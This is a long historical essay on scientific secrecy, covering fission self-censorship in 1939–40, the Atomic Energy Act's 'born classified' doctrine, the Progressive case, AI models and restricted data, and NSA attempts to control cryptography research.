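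The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April. A week later *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, and Columbia had estimated about two. The Paris estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and it led some in Germany and Britain to alert their governments. Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and began experiments with uranium. The British work later helped persuade the Americans to expand theirs. Weart calls the outcome disastrous and says that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". That judgement seems generous, because German and Soviet physicists could have measured the number themselves, and Szilard's plan had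 no way to stop them.

Szilard took the defeat calmly. In July he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions hadn't come up yet, and that it might still be possible to stop certain publications later, as "a sort of second line of defense".

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a general reason why such pacts are fragile. Suppose several people who want only what is best can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because one person who underestimates the harm is enough. This is the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much,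 since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose n groups have the result, and each independently judges publication safe with probability p. A group holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance that at least one group publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1, the chance of publication is 41% for five groups and 88% for twenty. If each of the twenty groups is more careful and halves its chance of misjudging the danger, to 0.05, the chance of publication is still 64%.

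The French decision to publish fits the model in one respect. The French sincerely believed that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and their decision undid the restraint of Columbia, the Carnegie Institution and the British. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of ordinary uranium.

In other respects the model fits badly. Only two groups had the neutron result in March 1939, and for two groups the formula gives just a 19% chance, so the number of groups alone doesn't explain the failure. The groups also didn't judge independently. Fermi wanted to publish once Joliot's group in Paris had, and Joliot's group refused to hold back partly because of what it thought the Americans had done. The model assumes people care only about the common good, but Joliot's group also wanted priority and funding, and better judgement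 about the danger wouldn't have removed those motives. The plan to have journals record the date of each paper partly addressed priority, but it wouldn't have helped a laboratory that needed published successes to raise money.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. Fermi followed something like it when he agreed to abide by the majority. But it would probably not have helped Szilard, because a vote among nuclear physicists that spring would very likely have favoured publication. Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that a bomb was near, and Rabi warned Szilard that everyone else in the Columbia group opposed withholding results. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle.

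### How the American journals closed

Publication continued freely for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* records that physicists had published almost a hundred articles on fission by October 1939. In January 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton summarized the subject in a thirty-page review. Its 133 references can be read as one-line histories of the field, according to JF Ptak Science Books' *Turners bibliographic review of nuclear fission 1934 1940* (2013). Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but little changed in the neutral United States and Soviet Union.

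Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked Tate not to print it. With Albert Einstein's help, he also warned the White House that the paper would appear unless the government objected and took some action on uranium. The government's uranium committee met on 27 April but did not want to censor anyone. Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they saw fit.

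Voluntary silence was harder on some physicists than on others. Szilard had told the committee's chairman that a physicist who hadn't yet made a name for himself should be compensated for giving up publication. He had suggested a special fund to supplement salaries, but it was never set up. That April he nonetheless persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

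At an April meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a committee to control what American journals published. He soon began writing to editors on his own initiative. Under the scheme they adopted, editors sent Breit any fission paper they had doubts about. He circulated it to the five other members of his subcommittee, then told the editor whether to print it. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The subcommittee's parent body, the Reference Committee, covered every field of military interest, and within a year 237 journals were cooperating voluntarily.

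The war explains much of the difference from 1939. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". France was falling as he wrote. Breit's scheme was also better designed than Szilard's because it needed far fewer people to agree, which makes n in the formula much smaller. Szilard had tried to recruit laboratories one at a time, while Breit recruited editors, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. The European laboratories were also already silent, so an American who held back a paper no longer risked losing the credit to physicists in Paris.

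### What the committee held back and what got out

Smyth judged the arrangement very successful but didn't say how many papers the committee handled. The closest thing to a count is a list in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that Tate withheld during the war, but it covers only one journal. The full number may still not have been very large. Smyth adds that most American physicists soon moved into war work, which left almost no papers for the committee to review.

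Tate's list included two letters from early 1941 reporting the discovery of plutonium, which went unpublished for five years. In March 1946 Tate decided to print the withheld papers, whose authors were all in favour, but then began to worry about whether he was allowed to. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that more delay would only obstruct research, but he wanted Tate to check first because of a public panic about spies. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, told Tate that he had no legal obligation to consult anyone, but that a prudent editor would. Many of the papers appeared that April, a few months before Congress passed a law making such information secret. The discoverers still received recognition despite the delay, and two of them, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize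 in 1951.

The most serious leak came just as the system was starting. On 27 May 1940 Turner sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, which he predicted would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which gave the bomb project a second way to get fissile material. Turner thought his idea was too speculative to do any harm, but he left that judgment to someone else. Szilard wrote back at once, hinting at an official effort to withhold papers, though that effort had barely begun, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

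Less than three weeks later the same journal printed a letter in which McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported observing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and didn't connect their work with fission, so they never weighed the danger. Premise 3 requires somebody to notice that a result is dangerous, and here neither they nor the journal did. Even Turner, who had just reviewed the whole field, wasn't sure about his own paper. This is an argument for having people who know what to look for review papers, as Breit's committee did from that summer.

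Turner's idea didn't stay exclusive for long. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a similar one in a secret report, and by December Cockcroft had written from Britain to recommend studying plutonium. Szilard's reactor paper had competition too. Weart lists French, German and Soviet groups that worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor was possible if they could find the right material to slow the neutrons. Premise 4 looks weak for results like these, which a good physicist could reach from the published literature, but stronger for a measurement that was hard to get right.

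### The graphite question

The best candidate for such a measurement is Fermi's work on carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that it absorbed very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had decided in favor of publication a year before, now asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

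In the usual telling, withholding Fermi's figure changed the course of the German programme. Experimenters in Germany measured the same quantity later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never got enough of it. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, tells much the same story and thinks the German effort might have been significantly different if the figure had been published.

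The historian Mark Walker disputes this in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). On his account, the German army's research office learned from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, that impurities had spoiled the measurement and that pure enough graphite would work. The office chose heavy water because purifying graphite at the scale needed looked too expensive and a plant in occupied Norway was already making heavy water. Walker also puts more weight on the army's conclusion, in early 1942, that nuclear weapons wouldn't arrive in time to affect the war. The army then declined to pay for an industrial effort, without which Germany couldn't have built a bomb even with an accurate figure for carbon.

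Walker's account of why Germany had no bomb is the more convincing, but on his account the secrecy still had some value. The German army was weighing the cost of purifying graphite against an uncertain benefit, and a reliable figure from Fermi might have persuaded it that graphite was worth the money. Withholding the measurement therefore probably kept a useful fact from the Germans and may have delayed their reactor, though it probably wasn't the reason they had no bomb. The secrecy also had a drawback for the Allies. The British followed the French refugees in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice, and Weart believes Fermi's result could have redirected them too.

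### What the silence gave away

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from American physicists' silence that they were secretly working on a bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, a result that JF Ptak Science Books describes as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. According to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh early in 1942 to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the well-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

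Soviet spies had been sending Moscow reports of British bomb research since the previous autumn, so it is hard to say how much warning Flerov's letter added. But his inference was correct, and it required only a library. The Americans had done little to hide that they were censoring themselves. *Time* reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open. Breit's committee let harmless fission papers through, which might have filled some of the gap, but it couldn't easily disguise the absence of so many familiar names.

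Szilard had reasoned similarly about Germany. In April 1940 he wrote to Joliot again, saying that the Germans were reportedly preventing publications on uranium and continuing the work in secret. He asked whether this had changed Joliot's mind about delaying publication.

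## Secrecy by law: atomic energy after 1945

Gregory Breit's committee could ask an editor to hold a paper, but it had no power over an author who refused. The government gained that power by paying for the research. In November 1940 it signed a $40,000 contract with Columbia University for work on uranium and carbon. A year later, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, it had approved sixteen such projects, costing about $300,000. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw them, also saw recruitment as a way to keep people quiet. When the Navy wanted to refuse a scientist clearance because of petitions the scientist had signed, Bush overruled it in a letter described in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. He thought such people might talk less inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside it.

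From August 1942 the Army's Manhattan Project imposed much tighter rules. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), everyone working on the bomb had to sign over their inventions to the government, and barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. So by 1945 someone clearly had the authority to withhold results. The second half of premise 5, that they would also release those results in time, was still untested.

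### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a history of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth recalled that the idea had support from people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible, because they thought citizens had to understand the bomb to make political decisions about it. It also had support from people who wanted to disclose as little as possible. They thought too many people knew about the project for complete secrecy to last, and that an official account would set a limit on what those people could say. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, backed up that limit in his foreword by warning that anyone who disclosed more faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

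Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote the rule for what went in. As Quist describes it, each piece of information had to pass three tests:

- It was important for understanding the project, or of real use to scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew plus the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of fifteen, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

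The wording Quist reprints has "or" between the last two tests, which would make the rule looser than he describes. Either way, Smyth and Tolman had turned premise 4 into a rule an editor could apply. They asked how soon others would rediscover a fact, and defined "soon" by team size and a deadline.

The rule also meant hiding work that outsiders would struggle to repeat. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Groves wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry from the report because an ordinary scientist couldn't get the materials to do such work. Groves's side also removed approaches to bomb design but left in the basic nuclear physics. The plutonium works at Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources, got two paragraphs. Groves did want more people named, because he feared that anyone denied credit would later claim it and give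 away secrets. Chemists and metallurgists still wrote Smyth angry letters for years.

President Truman made the final decision to publish the report, on the advice of Bush, Groves and others. Leo Szilard was attacking it in public by September, though Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to criticise Groves. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) note in *Roundtable Review 15-11* that Soviet bomb scientists read the report and that a Russian edition came out in 1946.

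Smyth argued that the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that a bomb could be made. He thought any great industrial country could then build one eventually, and by 1962 he didn't think a delay of even a year or two would have mattered much. He was defending his own work, and he admitted that nobody could estimate how much other countries had gained from published information. His comparison with the hydrogen bomb supports his case a little more, since the United States released no official information about that weapon and the Soviet Union still built one very quickly.

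The report was a first stage of disclosure with no second stage planned. Truman ordered that no new information come out, and Groves was happy to leave the problem to Congress. When legislation stalled, he asked Tolman to lead a committee of seven scientists on what to declassify. In November 1945 they advised that close control of scientific information probably made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Their advice gave a reason for secrecy and a rough limit on how long it would be useful, which few of its supporters had offered before. By the end of 1946 the Army had declassified about 500 documents, out of hundreds of thousands.

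### Secret from the moment it exists

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law, in December 1945, called for "free dissemination" of basic science. Early in 1946 Americans learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate basic science from technical know-how and changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

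The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, created a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Under ordinary classification, information is open until an official decides to make it secret. President Carter's 1978 order generally stopped officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired an interest in it. Restricted data, in the government's view, is secret from the start, without any official's decision. This would include a new bomb design thought of by a physicist with no government connection. Officials came to call such information "born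 classified", a phrase that isn't in the Act.

So if officials do nothing, a new idea covered by the Act stays secret indefinitely. The Act's test for release was also hard to meet, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. In 1953 the lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen told Congress that the Commission faced an "almost impossible burden" of proof. He proposed that atomic data be "born free", with exceptions for weapons and for anything the Commission found a positive reason to withhold.

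Congress came closest to writing the second half of premise 5 into law when it revised the Act in 1954. A clause in the House bill would have ended the secrecy of restricted data after three years unless someone had specifically found, in the last six months, that it still needed protection. Congress left the clause out. The law still requires only that officials release data "from time to time" (Counsel Stack, *42 U.S.C. § 2162*).

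Without a deadline, secrecy could also outlast any danger. Quist cites a 1995 federal inquiry which found that Commission officials had withheld documents about radiation experiments on people in 1947 and 1948. Their reasons included two that were unrelated to weapons, public relations and the risk of lawsuits.

### What loosened the rules

The government did open a great deal. In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrets, gave these estimates, as Quist reports them:

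| Field | Share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separating uranium isotopes | about 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapons | about 50% | 1993 |

The least dangerous material was released first, as a supporter of premise 5 would hope. But most of the material came out because people pressed for its release. Laboratory scientists prodded the Commission into opening its first few topics. Then companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology abroad under the Atoms for Peace programme. He told Congress in 1954 that rules written for an American monopoly no longer fitted the facts. The new Act let companies see some restricted data if they accepted the Commission's security rules, and it relaxed the test for release to whether publication posed an "undue risk". Between April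 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports and declassified 10,916 of them.

James Beckerley, the Commission's director of classification, also told Congress in 1953 that it was pointless to withhold reactor data once other countries had published the same data. Rediscovery weakened the case for secrecy, and officials had industrial and diplomatic reasons to release reactor data, but no comparable reasons to release weapons information.

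Releasing documents in bulk was also risky. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 reviewers went through 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. In 1978 a visitor without clearance found a report with secret weapon design information in the open section of the laboratory's library, and found another a year later. Government auditors put the share of wrongly declassified documents in the 1973 batch at 6%. The Department then ordered that all of the roughly 1.4 million documents declassified in an eight-year review go back under protection until someone had rechecked them. This gave officials good reason to keep a document secret when in doubt.

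The end of the Cold War brought another push for openness. From 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, ran an Openness Initiative that declassified large amounts of material. Secrecy News (2021), reviewing Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, called the initiative the sharpest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report and complained that Wellerstein had underrated it. Wellerstein gives more attention to activists who tried to uncover secrets, which fits his view that nuclear secrecy was "always controversial and contested". In 1997 the Energy Department's own reviewers recommended abolishing the "born classified" principle, but it is still part of the law.

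### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, before China's first bomb test, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California began an experiment to find out what the government's remaining atomic secrets protected. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden. According to the Nuclear Museum, their task was to produce "a credible weapon design" from unclassified sources alone.

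Under the Act, even what the three worked out from public sources would be restricted data, so they needed security clearances and had to work inside the laboratory's fence. The staff kept them away from their colleagues in case someone's expression gave them a hint.

They succeeded, at least on paper. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The participants later told journalists that their device would have matched the force of the Hiroshima bomb. When the Department of Energy released part of the final report in 1995, the material it withheld included the list of publicly available works the three had read.

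Nobody built the device. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Wellerstein points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material and assembling a weapon without getting killed. The experiment therefore suggests that by the mid-1960s secrecy about basic design no longer gave much protection, and that the main barrier was the difficulty of getting the material. Governments negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took a similar view, and set up inspections of nuclear materials instead of trying to control what people knew.

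### United States v. The Progressive

Nobody had settled whether the Act covered ideas from people outside the government. After companies took an interest in enriching uranium by themselves, the Commission spent five years in the 1960s drafting a rule that said it did, but never issued it. The historian Richard Hewlett, in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations report, found that a Justice Department lawyer had objected in 1965. The lawyer thought Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to take so drastic a step. The Department later accepted a milder version, but the New York City Bar Association still considered it a breach of free speech.

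The question reached a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had written an article for a Wisconsin magazine, *The Progressive*, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, says Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the design. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The Department replied that parts were restricted data and asked the editors to cut them. When the editors refused, the government sued.

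Government lawyers accepted that some of the information was public, but argued that Morland had combined it in a new way. Judge Robert Warren agreed that the article contained vital concepts he couldn't find in public sources. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued.

The magazine appealed, but in August a California programmer named Charles Hansen sent a letter containing substantially the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On 15 September the government obtained an order stopping a Berkeley student paper from printing the letter. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it the next day, and the day after that the government dropped its case, so the appeal court never ruled.

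The Department of Energy still counted the case as a success because two courts had enforced the Act. That was fair as a legal point, but the government had gained only about six months of delay. It had also revealed that a journalist's account of the hydrogen bomb was good enough to worry its experts. But understanding how a hydrogen bomb works is a long way from building one, and a country needs an ordinary atomic bomb first. The reviewers of 1997 sensibly thought secrecy "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country's first nuclear weapon, though it could add a lot to the time and cost of more advanced ones.

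### Whether an AI model can break the Act

*AI "Born Secret"?*, a recent paper by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that the Act could apply to AI. It starts from the government's claim in the *Progressive* case that combining public facts can produce restricted data. A language model also combines public facts. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model gave a user instructions for a nuclear weapon, its developer might be unlawfully communicating restricted data, even if the model had learned only from public text. If the model stays on the company's servers and has working filters, perhaps only the output would be secret, but the trained parameters of an open-weight model might be secret too if users could extract the information from them.

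The Act punishes anyone who communicates such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe somebody will use it to do so. A developer would say it had no such intent. Zhang and Henderson answer that Warren seemed to infer "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article, and that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might pose nuclear risks.

This relies heavily on one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which binds no other court and was never reviewed on appeal. Warren was also ruling on a finished article, whereas a developer releasing a model doesn't know what output it will give each user. The doubts from the 1960s about private ideas remain, and so does the constitutional problem, since American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance.

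Developers would also struggle to know whether they were complying. *The Progressive*'s lawyers complained that ordinary citizens couldn't tell what was still restricted, and an AI company without security clearances is in the same position. The government could do the checking instead, as it did for Anthropic in tests reported in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Zhang and Henderson think such private conversations may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will follow, and they want the government to publish clear thresholds. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. In that case, they suggest, governments might do better to focus on the steps between knowing how to make a weapon and having one.

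## Review and export licences: cryptography, 1975 to 2000

Atomic secrecy rested on an Act of Congress. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted a similar law for cryptography but couldn't get it. It relied instead on patent law, research money, a voluntary review of papers and export licences. By 2000 the government had given up most of these controls, even though encryption was much stronger than in 1975 and anyone with a computer could use it. According to the tightening argument, the government should have added controls as encryption became stronger and easier to get.

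### What the NSA stood to lose

In ordinary encryption the sender and receiver share a secret key, so someone has to deliver it beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that anyone might be tapping. The two people openly choose a prime number p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks a secret b and does the same with g^b. Each raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both end up with the remainder of g^(ab). With p = 11 and g = 2, secrets of 3 and 4 produce the messages 8 and 5, and both arrive at the key 4. An eavesdropper who sees all the messages still has to work backwards to one of the secrets. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it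 with numbers hundreds of digits long.

This was the first published form of public-key encryption. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised another, known as RSA. The receiver publishes the product of two large primes, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the primes secret, since they are needed to read it. When *Scientific American* described the scheme in August 1977, the three offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They got 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine.

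*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several fears the NSA had about research like this. Foreign governments might learn that their existing codes were weak, or adopt ciphers that the agency couldn't break. Academics might also discover principles that American codes relied on, and those codes stayed in service for decades. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing machines to last until 2030.

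NSA officials made much the same case in private. In classified lectures printed as *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), David Boak told newcomers to the agency that first-class American mathematicians were likely to educate the countries it listened to. He thought it possible but less likely that they would publish an attack on an American system. He also complained that the Soviet Union had never released a word about its own cryptography, so the agency was spending "small fortunes" to collect the kind of information that Americans were giving away.

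Hellman saw some merit in the NSA's case. But in a 1980 draft paper quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, he replied that only third-world countries still lacked secure equipment, and that even they were acquiring it. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the agency could break just 4% of the messages it intercepted. Meanwhile, American businesses were sending more and more information by computer, where foreign spies and criminals could read it.

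Kahn's figure was an outsider's guess, and the 4% might have included messages of enormous value. Hellman's other point, that a cipher is a defence against thieves as well as the NSA, was stronger. Someone applying premise 2, that publishing eventually helps misusers more than defenders, would have to count as defenders every bank and company that a good cipher protects. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, found that government policy took almost no account of them. The policy served military and diplomatic security, although insecure civilian networks were also becoming a threat to the country.

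### A warning and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that the NSA was behind the letter, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

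Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Hellman said he had tried to avoid "stepping on [the] toes" of the NSA, but its staff wouldn't tell him which topics to avoid. Schwartz found that neither the classification rules nor the Atomic Energy Act covered the work. That left the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which, read broadly, might treat a talk on cryptography as an arms export, but a prosecution might well fail under the First Amendment. Schwartz concluded that publishing was legal. Hellman remembered him adding that Stanford would defend him in court, but "we can't go to jail for you".

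Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's students present their own papers. They weren't Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to pay their legal costs, and a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and none of the three was prosecuted.

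The government had clearer legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency thought its disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. Some inventors in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both orders within months.

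Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in print. He decided on the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed about it, and told *Science* that in such cases "we should err on the side of national security". Boak said more frankly in his lectures that people at the agency were quite capable of claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none, and gave patent secrecy for trivial devices as an example.

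Invention secrecy also did badly on timely release, the second half of premise 5. Congress had let secrecy orders run without review until six months after the end of the national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950. The emergency stayed in force for decades, so the agencies didn't have to reconsider those orders until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations found that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force for most of the previous two decades, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. Once the deadline was real, it prompted the NSA to start reviewing its orders before the emergency ended, and by 1980 the agency had seven left, six of them for inventions more than forty years old.

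Patent secrecy couldn't stop someone who simply published, so Inman asked an internal panel what else the agency could do. It gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. He first sought a law. According to the agency's internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to remove military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration cared about academic freedom.

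The arms export law was a weak substitute. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that applying it to the ideas of private cryptographers was unconstitutional. The NSA's lawyers disagreed. The government didn't publish the opinion, so researchers kept worrying about a law that the Justice Department thought probably couldn't be enforced against them. A House subcommittee made the opinion public in 1980.

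### Control through research grants

The government provided most of the money for academic cryptography, which gave the NSA another way to influence the research. In April 1977 Boak and a colleague, Cecil Corry, visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. NSF officials had looked into this two years earlier and found no such directive, but they agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals.

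By then the agency's reviewers had already approved the most important proposal, for the NSF grant that Rivest later used in developing RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Even in 1981 Boak wasn't ready to accept public-key encryption as "a wave of the future". He objected that its keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, that senders couldn't decrypt their own messages, and that an impostor could supply a false key. These were real difficulties, but engineers found ways round them, and most encrypted internet traffic came to depend on public-key methods. The case counts against premise 3, that people can recognise a dangerous result before it is published, because the reviewers were among the best cryptographers in the world and still missed the threat.

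In the summer of 1980 the NSA tried to step in earlier, when research was still at the proposal stage. Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. On 14 August an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation wouldn't fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Inman rang Adleman to offer NSA money instead. He told *Science* that the agency simply wanted to sponsor good research.

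Adleman turned the offer down. He wondered what would happen if the NSA wanted to classify his results and he refused. Rivest pointed out that Adleman was studying what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question for all of computer science. If that counted as cryptography, it would be hard to exclude other research in the field.

The NSF did fund Adleman that December, on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant. It thought the clause was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his money in September 1981, after the two sides negotiated a new clause. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House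 settled the wider dispute by deciding that both agencies would go on funding the field.

### The voluntary review scheme

The House committee published its report in December 1980. It found no law giving the NSA authority over private research in cryptography, and "no shred of evidence" that such ideas were born classified. It urged the NSF to reject the NSA's attempts to get involved in grants on security grounds. It also criticised the agency for telling authors, in effect, that it would prefer them not to publish but couldn't say why.

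The NSA did have a reason for not explaining its objections. Boak gave the example of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. People kept asking whether the agency could break it. Answering no would reveal an upper limit on the NSA's abilities, and answering yes would reveal a lower one. In the same way, a detailed objection to a paper might reveal more than the paper itself. But without an explanation, authors had to take the agency's word for any danger, after it had wrongly tried to silence Davida.

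Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the agency's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought the security clearance that might have helped. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly with any cuts, changes or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. Authors could ignore the whole process, and those who disagreed with the agency's requests could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser.

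Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan. He didn't believe anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but he doesn't record what the authors changed. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had asked for only a few changes and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Its historians described the scheme as still in effect. Inman, however, remembered it falling apart after a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied. Perhaps it formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

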